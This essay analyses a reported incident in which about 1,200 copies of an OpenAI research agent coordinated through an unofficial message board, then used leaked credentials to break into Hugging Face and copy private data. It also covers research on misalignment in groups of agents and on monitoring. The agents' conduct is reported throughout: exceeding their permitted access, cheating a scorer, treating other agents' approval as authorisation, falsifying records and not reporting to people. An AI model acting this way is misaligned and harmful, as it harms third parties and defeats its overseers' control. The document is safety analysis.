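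The mistake was hard to discover because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others what had happened. Some agents ran experiments that risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the group. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chances. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off, but gave in after another agent told it the result could save hundreds.

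Many of these volunteers believed they had little to lose, so their sacrifices may have been smaller than they look. The agent that first proposed one of the experiments withdrew minutes before submitting its answer because it decided the risk to its own task was too high.

### From cheating to attack

The board's founder wanted to see records of other agents' attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had login credentials for Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found some exposed on the internet and posted them. The next day it found a way to obtain private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board took part, and the total reached about 700. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of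 code.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help the group.

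Some agents still observed ethical limits, though inconsistently. One asked the group for permission to email a dataset's owner a polite request for access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent appears to be the one that had found the stolen credentials. OpenAI adds in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a few agents refused to take part at all and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

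A search of about 1,300 agents' records found between three and six agents that considered telling a person, and none that did. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone, but didn't look for one. A few took their concerns to the message board, treating it as the proper authority.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. At first they had fewer than 300 records, which a later check suggested covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. By the last visit they had about 1,300, covering slightly more than 90 per cent. They couldn't question the research model, and OpenAI could remove unpublished information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free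 computing credits. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting decisions.

A more serious limitation is that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material. It often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records, apparently only as small tests. The figure of three to six agents is therefore an AI system's count from imperfect records, and could be too low.

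Outside critics have focused on what the investigation left out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the evidence came from that July week. The investigators did not examine the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems or how the behaviour arose in training.

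*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board several times, including in late May, but neither stopped them nor told senior staff. OpenAI confirms the May sighting, but says the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't understand its significance. There was also a warning on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how staff traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised board, then decided the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new board the next day.

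### What the group added to the danger

Single agents had broken rules before any group formed. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break into the software service by itself. Five days later, another used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file. OpenAI also found that some training tasks had rewarded this kind of cheating. A lone agent would therefore probably have tried something similar in July, and might have gained some access to Hugging Face.

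Sharing greatly increased the number of agents that could use each discovery. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has one chance in 1,000 of finding a way in. If they work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70 per cent,

and on average 1.2 agents get in. If they share what they find, the chance of a first success is still 70 per cent, but all 1,200 can then follow. Sharing also makes success itself more likely when a break-in has several stages, for the same reason that it helped Park and colleagues' teams finish puzzle games. No agent has to manage every stage.

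The board also let projects outlast the agents that began them. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for unknown reasons. The eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by then, and the attack soon faded. But after 13 July, a new set of agents found the board and adopted some of the first group's methods.

Approval from other agents weakened the remaining restraint. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although neither agent had the right to approve the attack.

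Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A lone agent couldn't have done some of the group's experiments, because it can't learn from a test that ends its own run. But the agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. OpenAI could find out by repeating the test in a properly sealed environment and letting only half the agents exchange messages. It would have to use a different model, because it has locked away the research model.

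### Well-behaved agents in badly behaved groups

The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that good agents go wrong in groups, because training had already rewarded some cheating. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave single agents and teams 12 tasks in which unethical choices could be good for business. One task was to increase a regional bank's profits, and a real lender had increased its own through discriminatory loans. Another was to build a news recommender using data in which false stories attracted more views.

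With Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, teams served the business goals better than single agents did but followed Anthropic's published guidelines less closely. Human raters scored the ethics of the business proposals from 0 to 1, giving those from single agents an average of 0.72 and those from teams 0.38. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap in the AI grader's scores.

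The teams' messages suggest why. Managers split the work into narrow parts and left ethical limits out of the instructions. Colleagues stopped emailing agents that raised objections. In one software project, an agent that had built a balanced recommender approved a colleague's plan to promote as much misinformation as possible.

Discussion alone doesn't seem to explain why the teams behaved worse. In the business tasks, the researchers also told the single agent to simulate a discussion among consultants, and it still behaved better than the teams. This may be because the single agent could see the whole problem.

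A newer model closed most of the gap on two kinds of task. The table shows how much lower the teams' ethics scores were than single agents' scores:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Deciding whom to treat for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Better training of individual agents can therefore improve a team's behaviour, but doesn't always. The effect also depends on the model. GPT-4.1 scored poorly both alone and in a team. Conformity can also cause trouble. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) finds that with some models, a large enough starting majority turns a group against the opinion it would otherwise reach.

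### Trusting strangers

OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official messaging tool, and it thinks this also taught them to cooperate through unofficial channels. During one of the research model's training runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

Agents on the board had no reliable way to tell who had written a message. On 13 July one of them accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody had intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day they had signed 429 of the roughly 63,000 messages posted since the board began. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature shows only that the same sender wrote two messages, not that the sender is honest or has authority over anyone.

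The agents in July mostly dealt with copies of themselves. *Understanding AI* raises the harder question of what happens when an agent trained to cooperate meets other people's agents on the open internet. A seller's agent might tell a shopping agent that the shopper has already approved a higher price. An agent that accepted "GO" from a stranger on a message board might accept that claim too, but the July records don't show how often this would happen.

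OpenAI is building training tasks to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. But an agent that distrusts everything it reads can't benefit from working with others. A sensible rule would be to treat another agent's message as information, never as permission. An agent could then test another agent's claim to have found a better way to pack shapes, but would still need its user or operator to approve anything outside its task.

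### Who is responsible?

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and no single agent planned the whole attack. One asked for credentials, another found them, and others handed out jobs. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls the difficulty of tracing responsibility in large groups of agents the "problem of many hands". Shen and colleagues suggest that adding a reviewer can make this worse, because each agent may assume that someone else is looking after ethics.

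Responsibility was also scattered among the people. One team saw the board in May, on-call staff traced activity to it in June, and leaders missed its significance in July. Still, OpenAI ran all the agents and chose their safeguards, which made this case easier in one respect. If the agents had belonged to a hundred companies, it might have been hard to establish which one should have stopped them.

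OpenAI now plans to specify who must respond to such behaviour, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When a severe alert arrives, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the June test. But the people given these responsibilities can act only on information that reaches them, and staff who often pause expensive work may come under pressure to call alerts false.

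### Reading messages and closing channels

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and seldom reasoned about hiding it from people. However, OpenAI used this incident to help improve its monitoring techniques, so a fairer test would use incidents that it didn't use for that purpose.

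People couldn't read everything. Reading 70,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person nearly 15 working weeks, and many of the messages made sense only alongside transcripts millions of tokens long. AI monitors are fast enough, but GPT-5.6 Sol interpreted other agents generously, which is a reason not to let a model monitor its own copies. Monitoring also doesn't help if people see the warning and carry on, as they did in June.

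Another approach is to limit which agents can talk to each other. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 possible pairs. Splitting them into separate groups of ten leaves 5,400, and a dangerous discovery reaches nine other agents instead of 1,199. The agents that solved the fluid-flow problem worked under a similar limit, though OpenAI's researchers passed ideas between groups. Such limits also keep useful discoveries from spreading as far.

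Such limits are hard to enforce because any shared service that agents can write to and read from may become a channel between them. The July agents were supposed to have no contact, and erasing their first board delayed them only briefly. OpenAI has since removed the software service from that research environment and is isolating its agents more strictly.

It may be easier to give agents less reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help. A simple way to contact a person would also have removed one of the agents' reasons for not reporting the attack. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software from its public products can make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer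 in this test.

### Markets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task people routinely do) may first appear as a network of narrower agents that divide up work according to their skills and tools. They call this "patchwork AGI". Because no single developer would have built the network, people might not notice when it became generally capable.

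They suggest checking whether networks of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone. This would use standard 4 as a warning sign. But Pappu and colleagues couldn't fully establish this for a team of three models on school mathematics, so it would be far harder to establish for an open market whose members keep changing.

The proposal has four layers of defence: the rules of the market, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would trade with each other in a closed environment. They would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check each action before it affected the real world. Prices, reputations and audits would give agents an incentive to behave safely.

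Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If four layers each independently miss one dangerous action in ten, one in 10,000 gets past all four. If a common flaw also defeats all four layers one time in 100, the overall failure rate rises to about one in 100. In July, flaws in a single software service gave the agents a way to talk and a way onto the internet.

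Incentives can fail as well. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) warns that if safety is costly, a market may drive out participants that comply. Agents may also misread what a system rewards. The July agents responded strongly to an incentive but misunderstood how the scoring worked.

### Would many systems be safer than one?

Some people prefer many AI systems to a single dominant one, because several systems can check one another. Evans and colleagues' proposal for AI institutions depends on this idea. The July attack looks like strong evidence against the idea, since about 1,200 agents could observe one another, most of those active at the time joined in, and none told a person.

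A defender of plurality can reply that this group had little diversity. Nearly all its members were copies of one model, they had the same kind of task and the same false belief about scoring, and none was assigned to report misconduct. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that using copies may reduce misalignment within a group. That helps only if the model is already well aligned, because copies that share a bad tendency can reinforce it in one another.

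An outside organisation did act as a check. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. It had its own systems and staff, and an interest in keeping intruders out. This is stronger evidence for having separate organisations with different interests than for having many agents. The check also came late, after the agents had taken private data and most of them had stopped.

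Having more developers also means more of them can make the same mistake. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including freely available ones, to reach similar hacking ability soon. Whether having more developers makes people safer therefore depends on how well the watchers perform compared with the additional attackers. Researchers could measure the watchers' performance by adding a few inspector agents to a sealed test, letting them report directly to a person, and rewarding accurate reports. Half the inspectors could be copies of the agents they watched and half could run on another company's model. Comparing the two groups would show how much independence improves the check.
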